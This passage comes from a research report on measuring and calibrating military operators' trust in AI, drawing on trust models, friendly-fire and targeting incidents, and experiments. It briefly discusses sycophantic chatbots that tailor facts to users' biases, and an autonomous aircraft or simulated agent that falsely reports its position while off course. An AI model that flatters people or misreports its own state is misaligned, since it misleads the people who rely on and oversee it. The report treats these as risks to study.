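### Heart, pupil and brain

Operators with different levels of trust can make the same decision to rely on a machine, so researchers have looked for signs of trust in heart rate, pupil size, skin conductance and brain activity. Sensors can record these without anyone questioning the pilot, although most of these measurements need special hardware, according to *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*. Interpreting the readings is harder. Lower skin conductance goes with higher trust, but also with lower mental load and less emotional arousal. Pupils widen with mental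 effort and in dim light. A pilot's pulse would rise as a missile approached, regardless of how much she trusted the YFQ-44A.

Stites and colleagues cite a study of a self-driving golf cart in which heart measures, questionnaires and behaviour agreed poorly. This may be because heart rate reflects stress or workload more than trust. Timing may also have contributed, since the heart measures covered the 20 seconds after each incident.

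Brain recordings can be more specific because researchers can tie them to a single event. In an experiment by de Visser and colleagues, participants watched a simulated algorithm make mistakes. A brain response that follows an error within about a third of a second was larger when the algorithm was 90% reliable than when it was 60% reliable, and larger in people who reported more trust. Stites and colleagues adapted the experiment for 24 employees of Sandia National Laboratories and only partly confirmed the result. The same response appeared after errors, but its size did not depend on the algorithm's reliability. The size of a later response did depend on reliability, but in one condition it was smaller in people who reported more trust.

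Even a consistent result would be hard to use in flight. The Sandia participants sat still and watched letters on a screen. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the recordings because of blinks, movement and other noise, then averaged the rest over many trials. They caution that operational settings can lack a clear event from which to time the response.

### OPTIMo

Another approach is to calculate how a person's trust has probably changed after each event. OPTIMo, the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model, which Xu and Gregory Dudek presented in 2015, represents trust as a number between 0 and 1. Every few seconds the model moves its estimate up or down according to the robot's performance:

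new trust = old trust + a + b × performance + c × change in performance

Performance is 1 when the robot is doing well and 0 when it is failing. The model then uses the operator's behaviour to correct its estimate of her trust. If she takes control, low or falling trust becomes more likely, unless something else explains the takeover, such as a new target for the robot. The model also corrects the estimate using any reports she gives of her trust.

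The constants a, b and c differ from person to person. For one participant they were −0.0089, 0.0153 and 0.0029, and the trust estimate was updated every three seconds. Before any correction for behaviour, the estimate therefore fell by 0.0118 in the first three seconds of a failure and by 0.0089 in each three seconds after that. It rose by 0.0064 in each three seconds of steady good performance. At these rates, it would take about 15 seconds of good performance to make up for nine seconds of failure.

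Xu tested OPTIMo on 21 people, most with a background in robotics, who supervised a simulated drone as it followed coastlines and roads. Xu fitted the model to half of each person's sessions and used it to predict their trust ratings in the other half. The typical error was 0.16 when the model updated every three seconds and 0.12 when it updated once per session. Predictions correlated significantly with ratings for only a third of participants. Significance was hard to reach with just five ratings per person, but simply adding up the "gained" and "lost" button presses produced a significant correlation for 38%.

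OPTIMo addresses takeovers unrelated to trust, and it could do so here because Xu had a record of every change of target. Software in a fighter would need similar records of orders and threats. Habit would be harder to record, although the model allows for a person's general tendency to micromanage.

### The beta model

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) uses a simpler rule. Its model keeps two running totals for each person, α for good experience and β for bad, and estimates trust as α / (α + β). This is the mean of a beta distribution, a probability curve over the values from 0 to 1 that generally narrows as the totals grow. Each success adds a weight w<sub>s</sub> to α, and each failure adds a weight w<sub>f</sub> to β. The model estimates each person's weights and starting totals from that person's trust reports during training and from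 data on earlier users. For most people in Guo and Yang's data, failures had the larger weight.

In an illustrative case, an operator has 8 units of good experience and 2 of bad, so her estimated trust is 8/10 = 0.80. One failure weighted 3 lowers the estimate to 8/13 = 0.62. She then needs 12 successes, each weighted 1, to return to 20/25 = 0.80. The table compares this case with a failure weighted 1, and with a failure weighted 3 after ten times as much experience.

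| Experience before the failure | Weight of the failure | Trust after the failure | Successes needed to return to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 good, 2 bad | 1 | 8/11 = 0.73 | 4 |
| 8 good, 2 bad | 3 | 8/13 = 0.62 | 12 |
| 80 good, 20 bad | 3 | 80/103 = 0.78 | 12 |

Bad experience lowers trust less when the record is long, but recovery takes just as much good experience as it would with a short record. At a trust of 0.80, the good total is four times the bad, so three extra units of bad experience always require 12 units of good to bring trust back to 0.80.

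The weights also determine where trust eventually settles. For a machine that succeeds a proportion r of the time, the estimate approaches r w<sub>s</sub> / (r w<sub>s</sub> + (1 − r) w<sub>f</sub>). With r = 0.9, this is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75 if successes have a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 3, and 0.90 if the weights are equal. If calibrated trust means trust that matches the success rate, an operator who weights failures more heavily will undertrust the machine however long she uses it.

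Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people with an average age of 24. Participants steered four simulated drones while looking for threats with the help of the drones' imperfect alerts, and rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, the model received the first ten ratings and then one rating in every ten. Its average error was 0.072, against 0.139 for OPTIMo, but the comparison is unfair to OPTIMo because Guo and Yang removed its information about people's behaviour so that all the models had the same inputs. They also did not compare their model with assuming that trust had stayed the same since the last rating, which might have done well because most participants' trust settled after the early trials.

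The model reduces the need for trust reports but does not remove it. Its error fell to 0.059 with a rating every second trial and rose to 0.085 with one every 25 trials. The model also fitted poorly for people whose trust swung widely, whom Guo and Yang call "oscillators", and for those who almost never trusted the drones, whom they call "disbelievers". *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) also found three types of trust dynamics and attempted to predict a person's type in advance.

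Guo and Yang's model assumes that the machine's reliability is constant and that everyone learns immediately whether it has succeeded. But jamming could change the machine's reliability, and the results of a strike might not be known until the next day. Between reports, the model updates its estimate of trust using only the machine's successes and failures. A fall in the estimate therefore shows little more than that the machine has failed, and the estimate would not fall if a pilot stopped trusting the YFQ-44A because of a warning from another pilot.

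### Tests with military pilots

Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, has tried to measure trust in a setting closer to combat. According to DARPA's *ACE*, the programme uses dogfighting as its test problem, and its aims include measuring, calibrating and predicting human trust in combat autonomy. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* reports that the contractor SoarTech modelled pilots' trust from physiological data and their interactions with the system. This shows that engineers can combine the two kinds of data, but not that the model matched how much the pilots trusted the system.

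Smith and Schnell's *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, which reports research partly funded by the programme, found that pilots' performance and trust rose and their workload fell with an attention calibration system. The performance gain is promising, but the rise in trust does not show that anyone can measure a pilot's trust accurately from moment to moment.

Researchers tested OPTIMo and the beta model in simulators, and the Army's questionnaire data came from exercises and demonstrations, so none of these results validates a trust estimate in military operations. Such validation would be hard because researchers usually check an estimate against the operator's own reports, and an operator in combat has little time to give any.

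## Do military users trust AI too much or too little?

The evidence on whether soldiers trust AI too much or too little is indirect. After an accident, investigators reconstruct what the crew believed. Psychologists give volunteers bad advice and count how many follow it, and other researchers ask officers for their opinions.

A count of known incidents will make overtrust look more common, relative to undertrust, than it is. An inquiry follows when a crew trusts a machine too much and kills an ally, but if a crew ignores a machine's good advice and the enemy escapes, probably nobody investigates because the loss looks like ordinary bad luck.

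### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented case of overtrust involves the Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile system. In 2003, its software classified each object on the radar, and the crew had very little time to decide whether to trust the classification. Users of current AI face a similar problem, although the Patriot's software did not learn from data as current AI does.

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both men on board. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

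A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria were broad, and the battery received no identification signal from the aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognising false alarms. The board concluded that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

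The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached a compatible conclusion in 2005 and recommended giving Patriot operators more control. Patriot units had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights and so few missiles, even a very low rate of misidentification was likely to kill someone eventually. Leaving most of the work to the software makes sense under heavy missile attack, when a slow crew may die. The crews' trust might have been about right for that kind of war, which the designers had in mind, but it was too high for Iraq.

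John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, studied the Patriot crews after the war and described his findings in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He blamed uncritical trust in the automation, but he did not think the crews were simply gullible. Their training consisted largely of rote drills, which taught them to follow the system's procedures and gave them little of the expertise they would have needed to question it. An order to "supervise" the software meant little to a crew that could not tell a good classification from a bad one. (Long hours of uneventful monitoring also dull people's awareness, which affects how well they can take over.)

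Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that before the Navy shootdown, commanders had responded to the loss of the Tornado by having crews keep their launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready. The battery then fired without a separate order to shoot, because its software was still set to fire automatically. On his account, people had already become warier of the system, but their precaution still left it able to fire on its own once the launchers were ready.

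### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. They did this even though an internal check of a sample had found that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites the report's description of these officers as a "rubber stamp" for the machine.

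If those figures applied to the whole list, one officer could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, and about 3,700 would have been mistakes.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides agree that a database existed and that people approved the strikes. The 20 seconds, the 10% and the length of the list come from anonymous sources, and no independent body has confirmed them.

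Even if the officers' account is accurate, it does not show that they overtrusted Lavender. They also said that the army had approved the use of its lists without requiring them to check the underlying intelligence. An officer whose superiors expect many approvals a day may approve the machine's suggestions despite doubting them. If anyone overtrusted Lavender, it may have been the commanders who set the policy. They knew the reported error rate and accepted it, perhaps because they overestimated Lavender or because they were willing to tolerate the deaths.

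### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, Iran. *Провал розвідки і технологій*, an article in the Ukrainian outlet Focus that relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports more than 170 dead. The US military has not formally accepted responsibility, but Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

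The reported cause is out-of-date intelligence. The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard base. According to Just Security, by 2016 it had its own fence, three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt, and it also had an online presence for years. The Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labelled it as part of the base, and officers at Central Command reportedly used those data to draw up the strike coordinates without checking them against current imagery. Focus reports that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system with no connection to the main target database, and nobody copied the correction into it.

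Accounts differ on AI's part in the strike. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials who say that the base would have been on a list of fixed targets that US forces had compiled over decades. On this account, people missed changes that an AI system might have caught by comparing old and new satellite images. The Arms Control Association, citing a preliminary assessment by Central Command, writes that the school was on an AI-generated target list, but it too calls AI's role unclear. Both accounts could be right if software assembled the day's list from the older one.

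The more telling evidence about trust concerns the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence for commanders. People involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to detect stale or contradictory intelligence by itself. If so, they trusted it to do something it did not reliably do. Maven may have been excellent at combining data from over 150 sources, and seeing it do that well could have led people to assume that it also checked the data. Lee and See would call this poor functional specificity. Maven's developer, Palantir, replied that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

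Misplaced trust in Maven is only one of the possible explanations. Several human checks also failed or may never have happened:

- In the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, human reviewers would normally have looked over the targets, according to Albergotti. Without older images for comparison they would have had little reason to doubt the label.
- An additional vetting process was optional. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, says it remains unclear whether anyone initiated it.
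- The Pentagon had cut its teams for reducing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from it checked the Minab site, as Focus reports.

The pace of the campaign made it harder to doubt the AI. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. That averages one target every 86 seconds, although staff had prepared many of them in advance. *AI at war in Iran* (Harding, 2026) reports that Cooper insisted a human always made the final decision about what to strike. He may well be right, but human approval doesn't protect against a wrong label if the person approving the target relies on that label.

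Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had since made dozens of changes to Maven. According to The Yeshiva World's account of that report, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Maven still cannot correct errors in the authoritative databases, and officials say it neither selects nor removes targets on its own.

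These changes bring Maven closer to what some staff apparently believed it already was, but they could also increase overtrust. If no warning appears, an analyst who knows that Maven looks for inconsistencies may assume that somebody has checked the site, when Maven may have had no newer information. Neither the findings of the Pentagon's inquiry nor information about how well the changes work is public.

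### The report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes an incident during the Iran war in spring 2026. An intelligence report circulated across the US military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

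Flawed intelligence produced with AI almost led the US to board a Chinese ship, according to a CNN report that relied on four anonymous sources (The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship*, 2026). TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* gives the fullest account. An analyst used a chatbot to interpret information about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public material with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format for an intelligence report, and the military distributed it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the underlying information and found the mistake. The Pentagon did not comment.

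Keating says this looks like a textbook example of automation bias, and it may be one. However, no one has said publicly whether the analyst realised the chatbot had added its own interpretation, or what checks the report went through. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to feel confident while seeing less of the source material.

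The officers who received the report may not have known that AI had any part in it. If they didn't, they were trusting an analyst and a familiar format, and their opinion of chatbots didn't affect what they did. A commander who has lost all faith in AI can still act on its output if someone else has copied it into an ordinary document.

Neither CNN's sources nor later commentary establishes why officials looked at the underlying information. If one of them had become suspicious, the incident is an example of falling trust preventing a disaster, but if they were following a routine procedure, the procedure prevented it.

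People made mistakes out of misplaced confidence long before they used AI. In 2009, US Army Ranger platoon leader Ray Ramos authorised his men in Afghanistan to fire after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an approaching enemy. The fire wounded two Rangers. Ramos, who describes the episode in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), thinks AI that flagged contradictions between those inputs might have helped, though he opposes letting it make the decision. When an incident involves both AI and misplaced confidence, the AI may not have caused that confidence.

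### Experiments with wrong advice

In an experiment, unlike in Gaza or Minab, researchers know exactly when the machine was wrong and what each person would have decided without it.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues studied how people respond to a robot's advice about killing in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). The participants were all civilians, 135 in a laboratory experiment and 423 in an online one. Each played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of images, each marked as enemy or civilian, and then saw one of the images again without its mark. They had to identify it as enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their minds.

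When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision more than half the time in the laboratory and about two-thirds of the time online. According to the University of California, Merced, where Holbrook works, participants' first answers were right about 70% of the time, but their final answers were right only about 50% of the time, no better than chance. They also felt more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

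The researchers tried to make the stakes feel real by showing participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the aftermath of a drone strike. They also warned participants that the robot could be wrong. But the images appeared for less than a second, so participants had good reason to doubt their memory, and they had little way to discover that the advice was random. The experiment is strong evidence that people defer to an unfamiliar machine when they are unsure, but weaker evidence about an operator who has worked with one system for a year and seen its mistakes.

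Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn focused on experience in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They surveyed 9,000 adults from the general populations of nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

Participants who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Participants were also influenced by how difficult the identification was and whether the adviser was described as highly competent or thoroughly tested.

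Nobody has shown that the same curve holds in the armed forces. If it does, a brief introduction to AI could be worse than either no introduction or a thorough one. More than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel used the generative AI platform GenAI.mil within five months, according to TechRadar. Many of them presumably no longer avoid AI but have not yet learned where it fails.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, reports three experiments in which 1,372 civilians answered reasoning problems whose obvious answer is wrong. Most could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had set to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, accuracy rose 25 percentage points above the level for working alone when the AI was right and fell 15 points below it when the AI was wrong. Across the three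 experiments, when people consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they accepted its answer about 73% of the time and overruled it about 20% of the time. Access to the AI raised participants' confidence even though half its answers were wrong.

The second experiment added a time limit, which made people working alone less accurate. Correct AI advice offset some of that loss, but wrong advice still lowered their accuracy. In the third experiment, payment for correct answers and immediate feedback made people overrule the AI more often but did not remove the effect. This matters for command because a headquarters at war is under time pressure and usually lacks immediate feedback.

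All these participants were civilians, and their decisions could not kill anyone or lead to an inquiry. Military training might make people more sceptical of automated systems, but the Patriot crews' training made them less sceptical, so it would be unwise to assume that such training protects against automation bias.

### Evidence of undertrust

Soldiers' stated opinions of uncrewed and AI systems are much less favorable. For *Battlefield Responses to New Technologies* (2019), Schneider and Julia Macdonald surveyed more than 400 American ground controllers and observers, who call in air strikes, and interviewed some of them. The controllers tended to prefer crewed aircraft to uncrewed ones, especially when friendly troops were in danger.

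A controller who waits 12 minutes for a crewed jet while an armed drone circles overhead may lose people in that time. If the drone would have done the job as well, undertrust caused those deaths, though the official record will probably attribute them to the enemy. Whether the controllers surveyed were in fact undertrusting the drones, however, depends on how well each aircraft performs in the situation they had in mind. Human pilots also flew these drones remotely, so the survey shows reluctance to depend on an absent crew, which may or may not carry over to a machine that makes its own decisions.

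Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed officers at the Army and Navy war colleges about AI in military decisions. He reported in *AI and the future of warfare* (2023) that officers could support a military's adoption of AI without trusting it, which he calls a "trust paradox". An officer might think that the United States must adopt AI because its rivals will. Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow also surveyed American cadets on their attitudes to future war. Cadets and war-college students will command these systems, but such surveys are mostly about systems respondents have never used in combat.

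Attitude surveys usually leave out the AI system's accuracy, so they cannot show whether low trust is undertrust. An officer who says she would not rely on an AI system to choose targets may be right if the system is wrong one time in ten. Among the experiments above, Horowitz and Kahn's comes closer to showing undertrust, but the aversion it found in the least experienced people was slight.

The surveys and the incidents may also describe the same people at different times. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, note that operators readily list reasons not to trust AI, yet people often put too much faith in new technology once they use it. Two of the three are serving officers, but most of their evidence comes from driving. Drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and closer to the car in front than drivers without them, and some Tesla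 drivers fell asleep with Autopilot on. An officer could likewise express doubts about AI at a war college, then months later approve its suggestions all day when she has a long queue of them to review.

The available evidence suggests that undertrust is the bigger problem before people adopt a system, or when they can easily choose something more familiar, while overtrust is the bigger problem once the system is part of the routine and checking it takes time. No study has followed the same soldiers from before adoption into routine use, so this remains a reasonable guess.

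### What overtrust means for a takeover trigger

A rule that returned control to a human when trust fell would have done little in the overtrust cases, because trust did not fall when it should have. The crew that shot down the Tornado apparently believed the classification until it was too late. At Minab, the evidence that should have reduced people's confidence had been in a separate system since 2019. The analyst who wrote the report on the Chinese ship evidently believed the chatbot enough to circulate its conclusion. Lavender is harder to classify, because any private doubts the officers had seem to have made no difference to what they approved.

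The experiments strengthen the case against such a rule. Holbrook's participants became more confident when a random adviser agreed with them, and Shaw and Nave's became more confident when using an assistant that was often wrong. Even a perfect measure of their trust would have given no warning. A chatbot that flatters its user could make the error still harder to catch, because a commander with a mistaken theory would trust it more the more it misled him. The Chinese military's newspaper, PLA Daily, has warned of AI that alters facts to suit its users' biases, as Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*.

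Undertrust would produce the opposite failure. Ground controllers who were uneasy about uncrewed aircraft when friendly troops were in danger would set off the takeover trigger at those times, even if the aircraft was working properly.

To catch the overtrust cases, a takeover trigger would have to respond to conditions that software can check regardless of the operator's state of mind. At Minab, the condition could have been the age of the intelligence behind a target. For the Patriot, it could have been a track that met the criteria for a missile in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

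## What breaks trust in an AI teammate, and what restores it?

In the Patriot and Minab cases, people's trust stayed high when it should have fallen, apparently because they saw nothing wrong until it was too late. When people do see a machine make a mistake, their trust usually falls at once. They can also lose more trust than the mistake warrants, or lose trust in the wrong machine. Researchers call an event that lowers trust a "trust violation" and the steps that follow it, such as apologies and explanations, "trust repair". They have tested these steps mostly on civilians working with simulated robots.

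### One visible error against many successes

In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students looked at slides of terrain around Fort Sill, a US Army post in Oklahoma, and used an automated aid to help them decide whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. The students at first considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. Explaining why the aid might err prevented this loss of trust, but it also led to the unwarranted trust described earlier.

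A common view is that people expect near-perfection from machines but not from each other. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which high expectations made trust fall more steeply after a machine's failure than after a person's.

Giving errors more weight than successes can be rational, though. Suppose an operator is 95% sure that a new aid is sound, meaning it is right 99% of the time, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is faulty and right only half the time. A correct answer is only weak evidence that the aid is sound, because even a faulty aid is often right. But a faulty aid is 50 times as likely as a sound one to make an error, so a single error cuts her confidence from 95% to 28%. She then needs six correct answers in a row to return to 95%.

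If she had expected a sound aid to be right 80% of the time, the same error would have lowered her confidence only to 88%. This may be why warning people that a machine is fallible protects their trust, since an error then surprises them less. But Dzindolet's students came to distrust reliable aids, so they apparently gave errors more weight than the aids' records justified.

A machine's failure can also make the human a worse teammate. Centeio Jorge and colleagues had 54 people play two rounds of a computer game in which they and a robot moved boxes out of a house. Players could carry light boxes alone but needed the robot's help with heavy ones. For half of them, the robot failed during the second round. These players trusted and liked the robot less, and became less trustworthy teammates themselves. Similarly, a pilot who has lost trust in an uncrewed aircraft might respond more slowly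 when it needs her help, which could make it perform worse and reduce her trust further.

### Competence, honesty and authority

An AI system that mistakes a truck for a tank has made an error of competence. If it leaves the area its commander assigned, it has exceeded its authority. If it then reports that it is still inside, it has given false information about itself, whether the cause is a design flaw, a broken sensor or an enemy who has taken control.

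The practical difference is how much else each error gives the pilot reason to doubt. After the mistake about the truck, she can check only the aircraft's vehicle identifications, but after the false position report she has to doubt everything the aircraft reports, including the data she would use to check on it.

In experiments on trust between people, published in 2004, Peter Kim and colleagues found that an apology repaired trust better after a failure of competence, while a denial worked better after an accusation of dishonesty, where apologising means admitting it. People seem to react similarly to a robot's explanations, even though a robot has no character to defend. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which trust recovered best when the robot blamed outside factors and worst when it cited a lack of integrity. This is a problem for designers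 because the explanation that restores the most trust may not be true.

Sometimes nobody notices that the machine is giving false information. In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues studied 22 teams that flew a simulated drone modelled on the Air Force's Predator. In each team, one student navigated and another took photographs. The students believed the pilot was a computer agent, but it was an experimenter using a restricted vocabulary. Near the end of the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly into enemy territory while denying that it was going there.

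Only 41% of teams caught the hijacking, although navigators had learned in training to watch for that location. About 65% overcame failures of the displays or of the agent's understanding. Teams that missed the hijacking had no reason to trust the agent less because of it.

### Misses, false alarms and timing

A pilot whose aircraft keeps reporting radars that aren't there will learn to ignore its warnings. If the aircraft misses real radars, she will learn to keep looking for them herself, even when it reports none. Her rating of her overall trust in the aircraft might fall by the same amount in both cases, even though her behaviour would change in different ways.

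Sanchez, in *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, complained that research had focused on how often automation errs and offered little more than suggestions about how misses and false alarms affect people. In a US Naval Research Laboratory experiment, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton found that participants paid attention only to how often the alarm sounded, regardless of how the automation behaved. The researchers attributed this to a simple reward structure and the lack of any explicit penalty for trusting the system. In combat, a false alarm may waste a missile and a miss may get someone killed, so operators would have more reason to care about the difference.

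Sanchez also wrote that researchers had almost completely ignored the timing of errors. If a machine never changes, an early error should reduce trust more than a later one, because the operator has seen fewer successes. The operator in the example above would have stayed more than 99% sure that the aid was sound if it had given her ten correct answers before its first error.

But machines and their surroundings change. An aircraft might carry out 50 directives correctly, then fail the 51st an hour after a software update or in the first minute of enemy jamming. Its earlier successes came under different conditions, so the pilot should take the error more seriously than that record suggests.

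### How distrust spreads

An operator who sees one machine fail may stop trusting others. Shaw found this pattern, called system-wide trust, in students supervising four simulated drones. Distrusting all four is sensible if they run the same faulty software, but if the only fault is a damaged camera on one drone, the operator wastes three good ones.

Distrust may also reach a team's human members. The students in McNeese and colleagues' experiment flew ten missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart, and faced a series of failures. Their average trust in the computer agent fell from 4.09 on a five-point scale after the first session to 3.54 after the second. McNeese and colleagues call the fall significant, but their overall test of the change between sessions gave p = 0.051, just above the usual threshold for significance. Every team experienced failures, so the experiment cannot show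 whether trust would have fallen without them.

Students in low-performing teams trusted both the agent and each other less. When asked whether they wished for a good way to keep an eye on their human teammate, they averaged 4.00, compared with 2.50 in high-performing teams. Distrust may have spread from the agent to the people, but poor performance could also have lowered trust in everyone, or the students' distrust of each other could have caused the poor performance.

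A second experiment with a simulated drone suggests the opposite. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues had 30 teams fly one normal mission and then four with failures. Trust in the AI pilot fell, while trust between the two humans, a navigator and a photographer, tended to rise. The humans also sent each other more information without being asked. Bhatti and colleagues suggest that shared experience brought the humans closer. Their results are not entirely consistent, because in one comparison the navigator trusted the photographer less after the failures than before.

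They also cite earlier work in which teams with moderate trust in the agent recovered from its failures better than teams with very little or very much trust.

People are especially likely to blame the wrong machine when results arrive late. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied 26 video-game players who commanded a carrier group in a simulated naval battle. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another recommended how many to send on the attack. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, and the result depended on the whole series of decisions.

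Scores depended mostly on the timing of the defence, and less on the timing of attacks. Players did best when they launched defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser's strategy was to launch several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, players often delayed their attacks, which were the attack adviser's area, and kept the kind of defence that was losing them the most points.

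Parakh and Feigh infer from these changes that players blamed the wrong adviser. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because players may have wanted to hold aircraft in reserve after a defeat. Even so, headquarters staff could easily blame the wrong AI system. If one system summarises intelligence and another drafts plans from the summary, a bad summary will produce a bad plan, and staff may lose trust in the planner. If they then took over the planning, they would still be relying on faulty summaries.

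### A house search with a faulty drone

Few studies of trust repair have used military participants. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022), in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, ran the same online experiment in the Netherlands on 64 civilians and 65 military personnel. The civilians were aged 18 to 30, and about half were men. The military participants were all men, aged 20 to 49.

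Participants watched about five minutes of video, shot from the viewpoint of someone searching two abandoned buildings in virtual reality. In each building a small drone flew ahead and gave spoken advice on each of three floors:

- On the first floor, it correctly warned of something ahead, such as a laser booby trap.
- On the second floor, it said that the way was clear, and the searcher ran into a thief or a smoking bomb. Neither did any harm, because the thief fled and the bomb failed to explode.
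- On the third floor, it again said that the way was clear. Participants rated their trust before they could tell whether this was true.

Kox and colleagues varied whether a drone stated how certain it was of its advice and whether it apologized after giving wrong advice. Each participant met a different drone in each of the two buildings, and only one of the drones gave certainty figures: 80% for the correct warning, 70% for the false all-clear, and 75% for the final all-clear. After the wrong advice, half of the participants heard an apology and the rest heard nothing. In the apology, the drone attributed its error to a faulty camera signal or faulty object detection and said, "I am sorry this put you in danger".

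The table shows average trust on a six-point scale, with all versions of the messages combined.

| Group | After the correct warning | After the wrong advice | After the third advice | Share of lost trust regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 | 33% |
| Military | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 | 49% |

Civilians and military participants both trusted the drone with certainty figures slightly more overall than the one without them. Average trust was 3.62 with the figures and 3.36 without them among civilians, and 3.54 and 3.35 among military participants. The figures also reduced how much trust civilians lost after the error. Civilians trusted the two drones almost equally before it, but afterwards they rated the drone with figures 0.43 points higher. The military data showed no significant effect of this kind.

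The apology raised trust among civilians but had no significant effect among military participants. Civilians' trust rose by 0.80 points after an apology and by 0.34 without one, so the apology added an estimated 0.46 points. The final gap between the two civilian groups was larger, at 0.74 points, but the group that heard the apology had already been 0.29 points ahead beforehand.

Kox and colleagues analysed the two groups separately and did not test the difference between them. With samples this small, an effect can reach significance in one group and miss it in the other by chance, so the results don't establish that apologies fail with soldiers. On average, the military participants regained about half of the trust they had lost, so they were not especially unforgiving.

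A few participants suggested afterwards that the apology's wording may have been the problem, because people in the military will say "I was wrong" or "I misjudged the situation", but rarely "I am sorry". Kox and colleagues also consider whether the apology drew attention to the error. If the wording was the problem, a plain admission might work better in a military unit, but the experiment did not include one.

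The certainty figures gave participants some information about how well the drone would perform. An all-clear with 70% certainty should be wrong three times in ten, so one error is not very surprising, and the civilians who kept more of their trust had some reason to. Participants learned from the apology that the drone had a faulty sensor, but nobody repaired the sensor. By the third floor, their trust had risen, although they had no evidence that the drone worked any better.

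### Apology, explanation, denial and promise

The apology in the house search combined regret with an explanation. In an earlier civilian experiment, Kox's team had found this combination the most effective.

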